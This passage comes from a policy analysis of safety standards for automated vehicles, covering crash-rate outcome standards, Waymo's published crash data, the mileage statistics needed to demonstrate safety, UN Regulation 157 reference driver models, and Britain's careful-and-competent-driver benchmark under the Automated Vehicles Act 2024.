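American supporters put more weight on innovation. In *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles*, Huddleston and Skorup (2019) urged NHTSA to grant exemptions freely. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They attached a 2016 comment by their colleagues Thierer and Watney, who argued that requiring government approval before sale would stifle the "creative, organic, bottom-up solutions" that unforeseen problems require. But neither comment proposes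 a limit on crash rates, and a limit that a company had to meet before selling anything would be the kind of prior restraint that Thierer and Watney oppose. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra's proposal to tie a company's sales to its record on the road is closer to an outcome standard.

### Harm, expertise and unfamiliar driving

Harm is only part of what people care about. When the British government held six public workshops on the subject, participants tended to describe good driving by how a driver behaves, not by crash statistics. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents reports in *Automated vehicles* (2025) that people are less willing to accept deaths caused by machines than deaths caused by human error. A limit on harm per mile also doesn't cap the number of miles driven, so even a very safe robotaxi fleet can add to total crashes if its trips replace bus journeys instead of car journeys.

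Manufacturers know more than regulators about their software, how quickly their cars react and how hard they can brake. They also know more about their own crashes and mileage. An outcome standard therefore doesn't remove the regulator's disadvantage, because the regulator has to judge the statistics instead of the engineering.

The premise about unfamiliar driving is the strongest of the four. A fast-reacting ADS can safely follow at a distance that would be reckless for a person. An outcome standard can also reveal the opposite problem, driving that looks correct but is dangerous. RoSPA gives the example of an automated vehicle that stops abruptly at an amber light and is hit from behind by a driver who expected it to continue. The vehicle followed the rules, but the crash would still count against it under a standard that includes every crash regardless of fault.

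Thierer and Watney used a model to estimate that slowing the spread of autonomous vehicles by 10% would lead to about 34,000 additional American deaths over 30 years. Huddleston and Skorup also cite a study by the research organisation RAND that found no plausible conditions in which waiting for much safer vehicles saved more lives in the long run. These models assume that the vehicles will become safer than human drivers, and they support early deployment under any kind of rule, not outcome standards in particular. A regulator that demanded statistical proof of a low death rate before sale would delay deployment longer than any badly chosen rule on following distance would.

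### How many miles without a death

The length of that delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile and a fleet has driven n miles without causing any. If the fleet were really as deadly as human drivers, the probability of such a clean record would be:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, the regulator needs this probability to be no more than 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

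n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, the fleet must drive 250 million miles without a death. In a country with half the American death rate, the fleet would have to drive 500 million miles.

In a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. They worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

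The zero-death test is also hard for good fleets to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. After one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to 395 million miles, and after two, to 525 million.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require a fleet to be involved in 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their 100 cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates, including 5 billion miles to prove a 20% improvement, and objects that they all rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is right, because the bell-curve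 formula gives about 78 million miles for a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, which is too few when even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test-driving them before release. That conclusion still holds for deaths, but they thought a few million miles might be enough to prove safety in terms of injuries, which are much more common.

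### What Waymo's crashes show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven enough to test that prediction. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. The study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

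Waymo publishes crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
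| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap between 3 and 58. A 95% confidence interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes for this fleet on these streets is probably between 85% and 99%.

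Insurance claims support the same conclusion. They also partly answer the question of fault, because a liability claim depends on somebody holding the insured party responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

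The data do not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them. A distance of 250 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, so Waymo's 271 million miles are not enough by themselves. The three or so serious crashes in the table include any fatal ones. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over the same distance, so one or two deaths more or less would change the answer.

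Counting deaths also requires deciding which ones to attribute to the fleet. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count made regardless of fault would include him, while a count based on fault might not and would require somebody to decide who was at fault in every case.

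The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far, and covers only cities without appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the vehicles keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The figures cover only one company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every American firm that reports ADS crashes, but it does not use mileage data, so it can compare the mix of crashes but not their frequency.

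### Which drivers, roads and crashes to compare with

"95% fewer" means 95% fewer than some estimate of human crashes, and that estimate depends on several choices.

Waymo compares itself with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for judging whether the service has made those streets safer, but it is too lenient for judging whether the software drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock used. If removing drunk drivers lowered the human death rate by that much, the fleet would need about 420 million miles without a death instead of 250 million. The real effect is uncertain, because alcohol doesn't cause every crash in which it is present and nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk. Waymo says it doesn't publish a comparison with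 unimpaired drivers because the mileage data is lacking.

Location matters even more. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. A rule that capped injury crashes at half the local human rate would allow the same software more than three times as many per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for the parts of each city where it drives most, but it can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

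Unreported crashes also affect the comparison with human drivers. An ADS operator must report even minor contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

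Crash rates can mislead when one counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If a regulator compared the fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 75% worse.

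Waymo has mostly made these choices openly and lets anyone download the data, but it still chooses what to emphasise. In June 2025, it changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). That focus is reasonable because serious crashes matter more and people report them more reliably. Under an outcome standard, though, the regulator would have to choose the measure, the benchmark and the corrections itself, and defend them against companies that would prefer others.

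### New firms and new software

A company that has not yet launched has no crash record. With 100 cars running constantly at 25 mph, it would drive about 22 million miles a year and need more than 11 years to reach 250 million. If the law required that many miles before launch, only firms that had already driven them under an earlier rule could comply. Waymo's record can't substitute for a competitor's, because the two companies may use different sensors, software and maps.

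Established firms face a similar problem whenever they change their software. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, it would have to keep one software version in use for about 62 weeks to cover 250 million miles. The table gives the equivalent time for other kinds of harm, assuming none occurs. The benchmark for deaths is the national rate, and the others are Waymo's benchmarks for the cities where it operates.

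| Kind of harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 62 weeks |

A real fleet has some injuries, so it needs more time than the first row shows. It could still show within weeks that a new version injures fewer people than human drivers do.

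It is harder to tell whether a new software version is worse than the old one. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. The fleet's rate would still be 64% below the human benchmark, so it would comply with most conceivable limits. Having about a 90% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would require data from some 20 million miles of driving, which the fleet covers in five weeks.

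Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, reasoning that dividing them would weaken the statistics. It approves new versions using internal tests and a safety case rather than the combined record, and it says the crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. So the company with the best evidence for its outcomes does not treat them as enough to justify releasing software.

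### Why Britain declined a numerical target

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle to drive itself. Some people suggested that the statement include a target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest drivers. In June 2026 the government published a draft without a target. The accompanying consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), gives three reasons for leaving it out.

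One difficulty with outcome targets is the shortage of data. Britain has no large-scale deployment of self-driving vehicles, and the department expects early deployments to be too small and too local to show whether a company has met a target.

The department was also unsure what to compare the vehicles with. Safety varies between types of road, and local figures are sparse. Official statistics may also miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems recording them. The department thinks this hardly affects the national trend but makes local comparisons unreliable. Early British services would probably need local comparisons, since each is likely to operate in a limited area.

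Finally, collisions are a lagging measure. The figures arrive after the event, so a minister deciding whether to authorise a vehicle cannot know how many people it will injure.

The last reason rules out using a crash rate as a condition of authorisation, however much data collection improves. It is a much weaker reason not to use one as a condition of staying on the road. The draft relies on ten principles about how the vehicle should behave, but the Act also requires ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year, including whether the vehicles are making British roads safer. The British system therefore still considers outcomes, but without a numerical standard. The data shortage may also be temporary, and the department limits that objection to the short and medium term.

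### Milder crashes, simulation and staged deployment

The simplest way for supporters of outcome standards to get evidence sooner is to measure milder crashes, which happen often enough to count, and assume that deaths will fall along with them. Waymo's record shows that this assumption is risky. Among human drivers, by Waymo's benchmarks, about one injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo. A regulator that had estimated serious crashes from the total number of injury crashes would have underestimated the benefit. With another company's software, the regulator could overestimate it. For example, an ADS that handled city traffic smoothly but occasionally failed to see a stopped lorry at high speed would have few minor crashes but some very serious ones.

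Near misses are more common still, and RoSPA wants companies to be required to report them. Several industry respondents to the British call for evidence said near misses are neither useful nor practical for judging an ADS. Another respondent pointed out that human drivers don't record near misses, so there is no human figure to compare an ADS's with. A regulator could still use near misses to compare one software version with the next.

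Simulation produces evidence before anyone is at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. It can't show how many new deaths the software might cause, because the reconstructed crashes include only mistakes made by humans.

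Staged deployment limits the number of vehicles until the company has a record, then allows more. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the choice as one between small risks in the short term and larger gains later. If the software were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo's benchmarks imply about 57 injury crashes and three serious ones in a first stage of 15 million miles, and the national rate implies 0.18 deaths. That many crashes would be enough to show that the software is no better than people, and the expected loss of life is small. The regulator could then allow 100 million miles, and later remove the cap.

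Staged deployment is the most convincing of these replies, because it requires a crash record only when a company wants to expand. But the regulator still needs another basis for allowing the first 15 million miles, such as a track test, a set of behaviour rules or a safety case. It also has to decide what happens when the software changes between stages. Returning to the first stage after every update would discourage improvements, but if no update required this, a company could earn permission with one system and then deploy another.

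### Averages that hide harm to one group

A fleet can meet a limit on total injuries while making the roads more dangerous for some people. If the vehicles in Waymo's figures had injured cyclists at three times the human rate, cyclist injury crashes would have risen from 9 to 195 and the total from 183 to 369. The fleet would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Many respondents to the British call for evidence wanted every group of road users to benefit, and RoSPA asked for separate collision rates for pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders and vehicle occupants. The British draft says self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". An outcome standard could set a separate limit for each group. Waymo would probably meet such limits easily, judging by its figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

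Outcomes are also hard to measure for smaller groups. Respondents worried that an ADS might fail to recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs or small children. If a group accounts for 1% of human drivers' injury crashes, a fleet must drive about 80 million miles without injuring anyone in that group to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer for them than human drivers are. Crash reports would also have to record who belonged to the group, which American reports don't do for most such groups. A test with a dummy in a wheelchair would show in an afternoon whether an ADS recognises wheelchair users, though only in the situations tested.

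Averages can hide particular faults too. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and would have met almost any outcome standard, so a regulator that could enforce only such a standard would have had no grounds to demand a repair.

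## The careful and competent human driver as the benchmark

A careful and competent driver does not drive past a ramp closure into a construction site, so a regulator that judged Waymo's robotaxis as drivers would have had grounds to demand that Waymo fix this behaviour, whatever the fleet's crash record.

Supporters of this approach want the law to treat the vehicle much as it treats a human driver. In Britain, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes this standard as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. It covers situations for which nobody has written a rule, and an authority can apply it before a fleet has any crash record. It is also a higher standard than that of the average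 driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk.

To apply the benchmark to an ADS, somebody has to work out what a careful and competent driver would do. One method is to build a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human driver that a computer can simulate in the same situation as the ADS. Another is to list the behaviours of a good driver and have an examiner look for them, as in a driving test. The UN's lane-keeping regulation contains reference drivers, while Britain has mostly chosen to list behaviours.

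### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 requires the ADS to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. If nobody could have prevented the collision, the ADS only has to make the impact less severe.

An annex to the regulation describes two simulated drivers as guidance on which crashes are preventable. They cover three motorway situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. Both simulated drivers can brake but not steer. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable and the ADS should avoid it too. A simulated driver that reacts slowly therefore makes the test easier for the ADS.

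*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model handles a cut-in. In Model 1, the simulated driver does not react to the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane. Once the car strays further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. The driver then brakes if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and otherwise waits. Deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s², an emergency stop, over 0.6 seconds.

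Suppose the simulated driver is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane, travelling at a steady 40 km/h, starts to move across. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second, so it shrinks by 6.4 metres during the 1.15-second delay and by another 3.6 metres while the driver brakes to 40 km/h. Model 1 therefore avoids the crash if the gap was more than 10 metres when the other car's sideways movement passed 0.375 metres. By this measure, an ADS that hits the car has failed if the gap was 12 metres at that point, but not if it was 8 metres.

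The delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking. If it drifts across at half a metre per second, Model 1 can start braking when the car is 10 centimetres over the line, but if it swerves at 1.5 metres per second, Model 1 cannot start until the car is 1.25 metres over.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model. Fuzzy logic replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1. The model predicts where the other car is heading and checks whether that car could enter the simulated driver's path, then whether the two would be too close along the road. If so, it calculates one score for how far the situation has departed from defensive driving and another for how close a collision is.

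While the collision score is zero, the braking is proportional to the defensive-driving score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 gives 2 m/s². Once the collision score rises above zero, the braking can reach 6 m/s². Model 2 never brakes as hard as Model 1, but it can start much sooner. Two seconds at 2 m/s² takes 14 km/h off the car's speed, which would remove most of the 20 km/h difference in the example before any emergency arose.

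### A test on 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested either model on real emergencies. They took their cases from SHRP2, an American project that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers and recorded their driving over two years. A search of the database produced 685 dangerous cut-ins, three of which had ended in a crash.

An earlier project had looked at 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It dropped cut-ins at very low speed or on curved roads, those that did not look dangerous on video, and those with poor data. It also dropped cases in which the driver had swerved instead of braking, since the UN models cannot steer, and cases in which distraction had contributed. Olleja and colleagues removed 11 more because the video was too unclear for a detailed reconstruction, and two because they could not tell when the driver had started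 to brake, which left 38.

For each case, they marked the position of the other car in the video and used the radar, where it worked, to correct the distance. They then removed the real driver's response, so that from the moment the driver began to slow down, the simulated car kept a constant speed until one of the models braked. The other car repeated its original path. As a check, they ran every case with no braking, and 24 of the 38 ended in a crash.

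| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still wholly in its own lane when braking began | 63% | 35% | 71% |

Model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of its 34 cases. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, the situation in which a fixed delay does the most harm.

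Three crashes in the 24 cases that needed a response is a rate of 12.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The humans had no crashes partly because the sample contains only near-crashes. That selection can't explain much of the difference, though, because only three of the 685 original events were crashes. The evidence of late braking is stronger, since it occurred in most of the cases, a pattern that would very rarely arise by chance.

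The comparison is probably fair to Model 1, because the volunteers are unlikely to have been unusually good drivers. Two thirds of the sample were under 35 and a third were under 25, and younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly. Leaving out distracted drivers would make the sample look better, but distraction had contributed to only 6.3% of the 685 events. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or worse, than to careful and competent ones. A model of a careful and competent driver should then brake earlier than these people did, but Model 1 brakes later.

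Model 2, by contrast, can brake too early. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues worry that this could make the test too strict. If a car wobbles slightly in its lane and swerves across two seconds later, Model 2 may have already slowed down for the wobble and so avoid the crash. The ADS would then fail the test for not avoiding a crash that no human would have avoided.

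They also warn that an ADS that braked whenever Model 2 did would annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. This objection is weaker, because the regulation uses the model to classify crashes, not to control when the ADS brakes. A fast-reacting ADS could ignore the wobble and still stop in time. The two errors also have different consequences. Using Model 1 can excuse an ADS for crashes that ordinary young Americans managed to avoid, while using Model 2 may hold an ADS to a higher standard than people meet, which many of the public want anyway.

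### Anticipation and surprise

The Joint Research Centre had reached a more favourable view of Model 2, its own Fuzzy Safety Model. The centre's paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared the model with the two in the original regulation and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formula for a safe distance. Those three either brake fully or do nothing. The paper found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of situations that count as unpreventable, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model was best at classifying situations from real traffic. Because of these results, the model was included in the proposal to amend the regulation.

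The centre evaluated its own model using recordings of everyday driving on German motorways. Such data are good for finding false alarms, and as Olleja and colleagues note, the centre found that the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking. But ordinary traffic contains few emergencies, so the recordings can't show whether a simulated driver reacts to one in time. A regulator needs data from both ordinary traffic and emergencies before putting a model into law.

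Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) have since run physical cut-in tests and used the Fuzzy Safety Model to grade the difficulty of each preventable case. An authority that can run only a limited number of tests could use such grades to choose hard ones, because passing a hard test is stronger evidence of safety.

In 2024, Engström and colleagues at Waymo published a reference driver model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with "eyes on" the conflict. Olleja and colleagues describe it as a model of surprise, in which the simulated driver starts to respond when events contradict its expectations of other road users. This could correct the main fault of Model 1, because a sudden swerve contradicts expectations sooner than a slow drift. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the approach. An authority that adopted it would still have to test it on near-crashes, especially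 because the model would be used to judge the cars of the company that developed it.

A better model of cut-ins would still not cover most driving. Three situations are enough for Regulation 157 because it applies to motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists. A robotaxi in a city also has to deal with situations such as a cyclist passing a parked van, a police officer waving traffic through a red light and a child behind an ice-cream queue. Each would need its own model and validation.

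### The standard in British law

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally. When judging safety, the transport secretary must pay particular regard to the Statement of Safety Principles. The Act's aims for that statement are that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with them than without them.

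The standard goes back to a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. They put forward three candidates, which the Department for Transport lists in its 2026 consultation:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

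Of three possible standards for an autonomous vehicle, the average driver is the easiest to beat. A driver who never causes an accident is the hardest, if taken literally, because even good drivers occasionally cause one. Both standards concern crashes, whereas the competent and careful driver standard concerns how the vehicle drives. A vehicle can therefore fail to meet that standard without hitting anything, or meet it and still crash.

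Everyone who answered the Law Commissions agreed that autonomous vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that ministers decide. The previous government proposed the standard of a competent and careful human driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Parliament then made that standard the minimum in the Act.

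The draft statement of June 2026 keeps to that minimum, although the Act would allow a higher standard. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence thought the minimum unambitious for a machine that never gets tired, and said that choosing it suggested the government accepted the present number of deaths. A survey by DG Cities, which the department cites, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Other respondents said that a careful and competent driver was already better than average, and that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives. One respondent feared that very cautious vehicles would provoke human drivers into aggression.

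The Department for Transport gives two main reasons for its choice. The first is that nobody has defined a standard higher than careful and competent, and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for a higher standard were the same as those they suggested for careful and competent. This reason is weak, because nobody has defined careful and competent exactly either. The stronger reason is that the UN's draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, which the department expected to take effect in early 2027, uses the same benchmark. A higher British standard would mean extra work for manufacturers and later deployment.

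### Five themes and ten principles

The department described the standard in terms of behaviour, having declined to set a numerical target. It grouped the qualities that respondents and workshop participants associated with good drivers under five themes, then wrote ten principles, which fit the themes roughly as follows.

| Theme | Principles in the draft |
|---|---|
| Vehicle control | Keep control of the vehicle at all times |
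| Hazards | Predict, detect and respond to hazards |
| Traffic rules | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code |
| Other road users | Behave predictably; interact safely with all road users, especially vulnerable ones; interact safely with emergency services |
| Road conditions | Adapt to the road and the weather |
| Outside the themes | Improve road safety for everyone; drive autonomously only within the system's limits; suit the territory where the vehicle operates |

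The draft's wording is general. It says a vehicle should "maintain safe margins" in bad weather but gives no distance in metres or seconds. It also says a vehicle should take "timely and contextually appropriate action" when it detects a hazard, a requirement any manufacturer could claim to meet. The most specific guidance on following distance comes from the Highway Code, which tells drivers to leave at least two seconds on faster roads and at least twice that in the wet. An assessor who held an ADS to that advice would be applying a behaviour rule written for human reactions.

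MPs had already noticed that the statement would leave a lot open. In March 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024), a member of the bill committee raised the case of blind pedestrians. Blind people learn to keep to kerbs and corners, and a competent driver can anticipate this. Anthony Browne, then a transport minister, agreed that autonomous vehicles probably couldn't yet tell a blind pedestrian from a sighted one, but said the bill dealt with the principles in the abstract. Under the current draft, vehicles should be considerate around disabled people, but it doesn't specify whether they have to recognise a white cane.

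One of the principles is stricter, and says that if a manufacturer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published crash comparison would not meet this standard because it includes American drivers who were drunk or distracted. The 38 near-crashes would not meet it on their own either. A company would therefore need to adjust or replace much of the existing evidence about human drivers before relying on it in Britain.

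The draft also depends on the department's assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. That is plausible, but a vehicle can drive correctly and still surprise people, for example by stopping abruptly at an amber light. Ministers can check the assumption only through their annual assessments, once there is a fleet to assess.

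The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Department for Transport, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the next day, the trade association ITS UK supports the draft as a foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

MPs debated driverless vehicles again on 25 November. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the authorities would keep monitoring vehicles after they reach the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft rules set no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate them. The concern is fair because a camera that a garage has refitted slightly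 out of line could make a vehicle drive badly even if it had passed every assessment.

The text was still a draft at that point. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it in 2027. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025).

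### Examiners who assess the software

General principles are easier to use when a trained person applies them. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles, on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They adapted these from the framework the DVSA uses to assess driving examiners, so the benchmark is someone good enough to judge other drivers rather than a learner who has just passed.

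Candidates for the job of driving examiner must drive for about 45 minutes on various types of road, find part of the way independently and carry out one reversing manoeuvre, according to DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025). For about five minutes they also talk through what they are observing, which risks they are putting first and how they plan to respond. Learners have to drive for at least 30 minutes in their test, according to DVSA's *Car driving test*.

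The agencies intend to use the competencies first for pilot services without a safety driver. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) says the assessment for such a pilot covers the ADS's capability, cyber security and software updates, and how the operation is managed. Applicants should talk to both agencies well before they apply. The Department for Transport expects the same competencies to help with full authorisation later.

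The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the examiner training programme of the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that level in several categories. This definition ties a vague phrase to real people whom the authority already knows how to select.

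A drive with an examiner can reveal faults that crash statistics would take months to show, such as hesitating at roundabouts or passing too close to cyclists. But it provides very little evidence about rare events, because a car covers perhaps 20 miles in 45 minutes of mixed traffic, while human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles.

Short tests work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who reads a busy junction well will almost certainly recognise a child on a scooter, even if no child appears during the test. An ADS might handle the junction perfectly but fail to recognise the child, because its abilities depend on its sensors and training data. The talk-through is meant to show how well a human candidate understands the road. A record of the objects an ADS detected and the movements it predicted, which an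 ADS can produce, would serve part of the same purpose, but the draft statement leaves explainability to other parts of the regulatory system.

Examiners have one advantage when testing software, because they can repeat the same drive as often as they like and the result applies to every vehicle with the same hardware and software version. Respondents to the British call for evidence added that simulation allows far more testing than any human candidate could undergo. The behavioural assessment therefore needs to be part of a larger body of evidence, as the department intends.

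### A benchmark without a definition

Several respondents told the Department for Transport that "careful and competent" isn't an objective measure and means different things to different people. A few pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, so it can't supply one for careful and competent driving. Participants in the public workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. In the United States, where federal vehicle standards must be objective, the industry has turned the same complaint into a legal argument.

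Courts have applied the careful and competent driver standard for decades without defining it. A court has to decide only whether one driver fell short on one occasion. It hears what the driver could see, how wet the road was and what the other car did, and the people deciding the case have usually driven in similar conditions. The same method should work for an ADS after an incident, probably with better evidence, since sensor recordings are more reliable than a driver's memory. The department suggests that its regulator could use the principles in this way when deciding whether to investigate or impose a penalty.

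An official authorising an ADS has to judge in advance how the software will drive in situations that nobody has listed. Courts have no experience of this, and they never certify anyone as careful and competent. Britain admits new drivers through a short test and relies on penalties, insurance and experience to improve them afterwards. A new driver who misjudges a gap endangers only the people nearby, whereas an ADS with the same fault will repeat it in every vehicle that runs the software. The courts' record therefore supports using the benchmark to judge incidents much better than it supports making it a condition of authorisation.

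Numbers from the courts don't settle the matter either. One respondent said that courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond, compared with 1.15 seconds in Model 1. In the earlier example of a car cutting in at 40 km/h ahead of one doing 60, a delay of 1.6 seconds would raise the smallest gap at which the crash is preventable from 10 metres to 12.5. A crash that began with a gap of 11 metres would then be the fault of the ADS under Model 1 but not under the courts' figure. The volunteers in the near-crashes, who were probably no better than average, typically braked sooner than a driver with either response time would.

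Britain has proposed letting the manufacturer make the initial choice between these versions of the careful and competent driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records the proposal, dated 31 May, for the guidance to the UN's new regulation. The manufacturer would explain how it had interpreted and applied the benchmark, taking national differences into account, and could use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. The authority would then have to judge whether that explanation was good enough.

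## Approving the manufacturer's safety case instead of the driving

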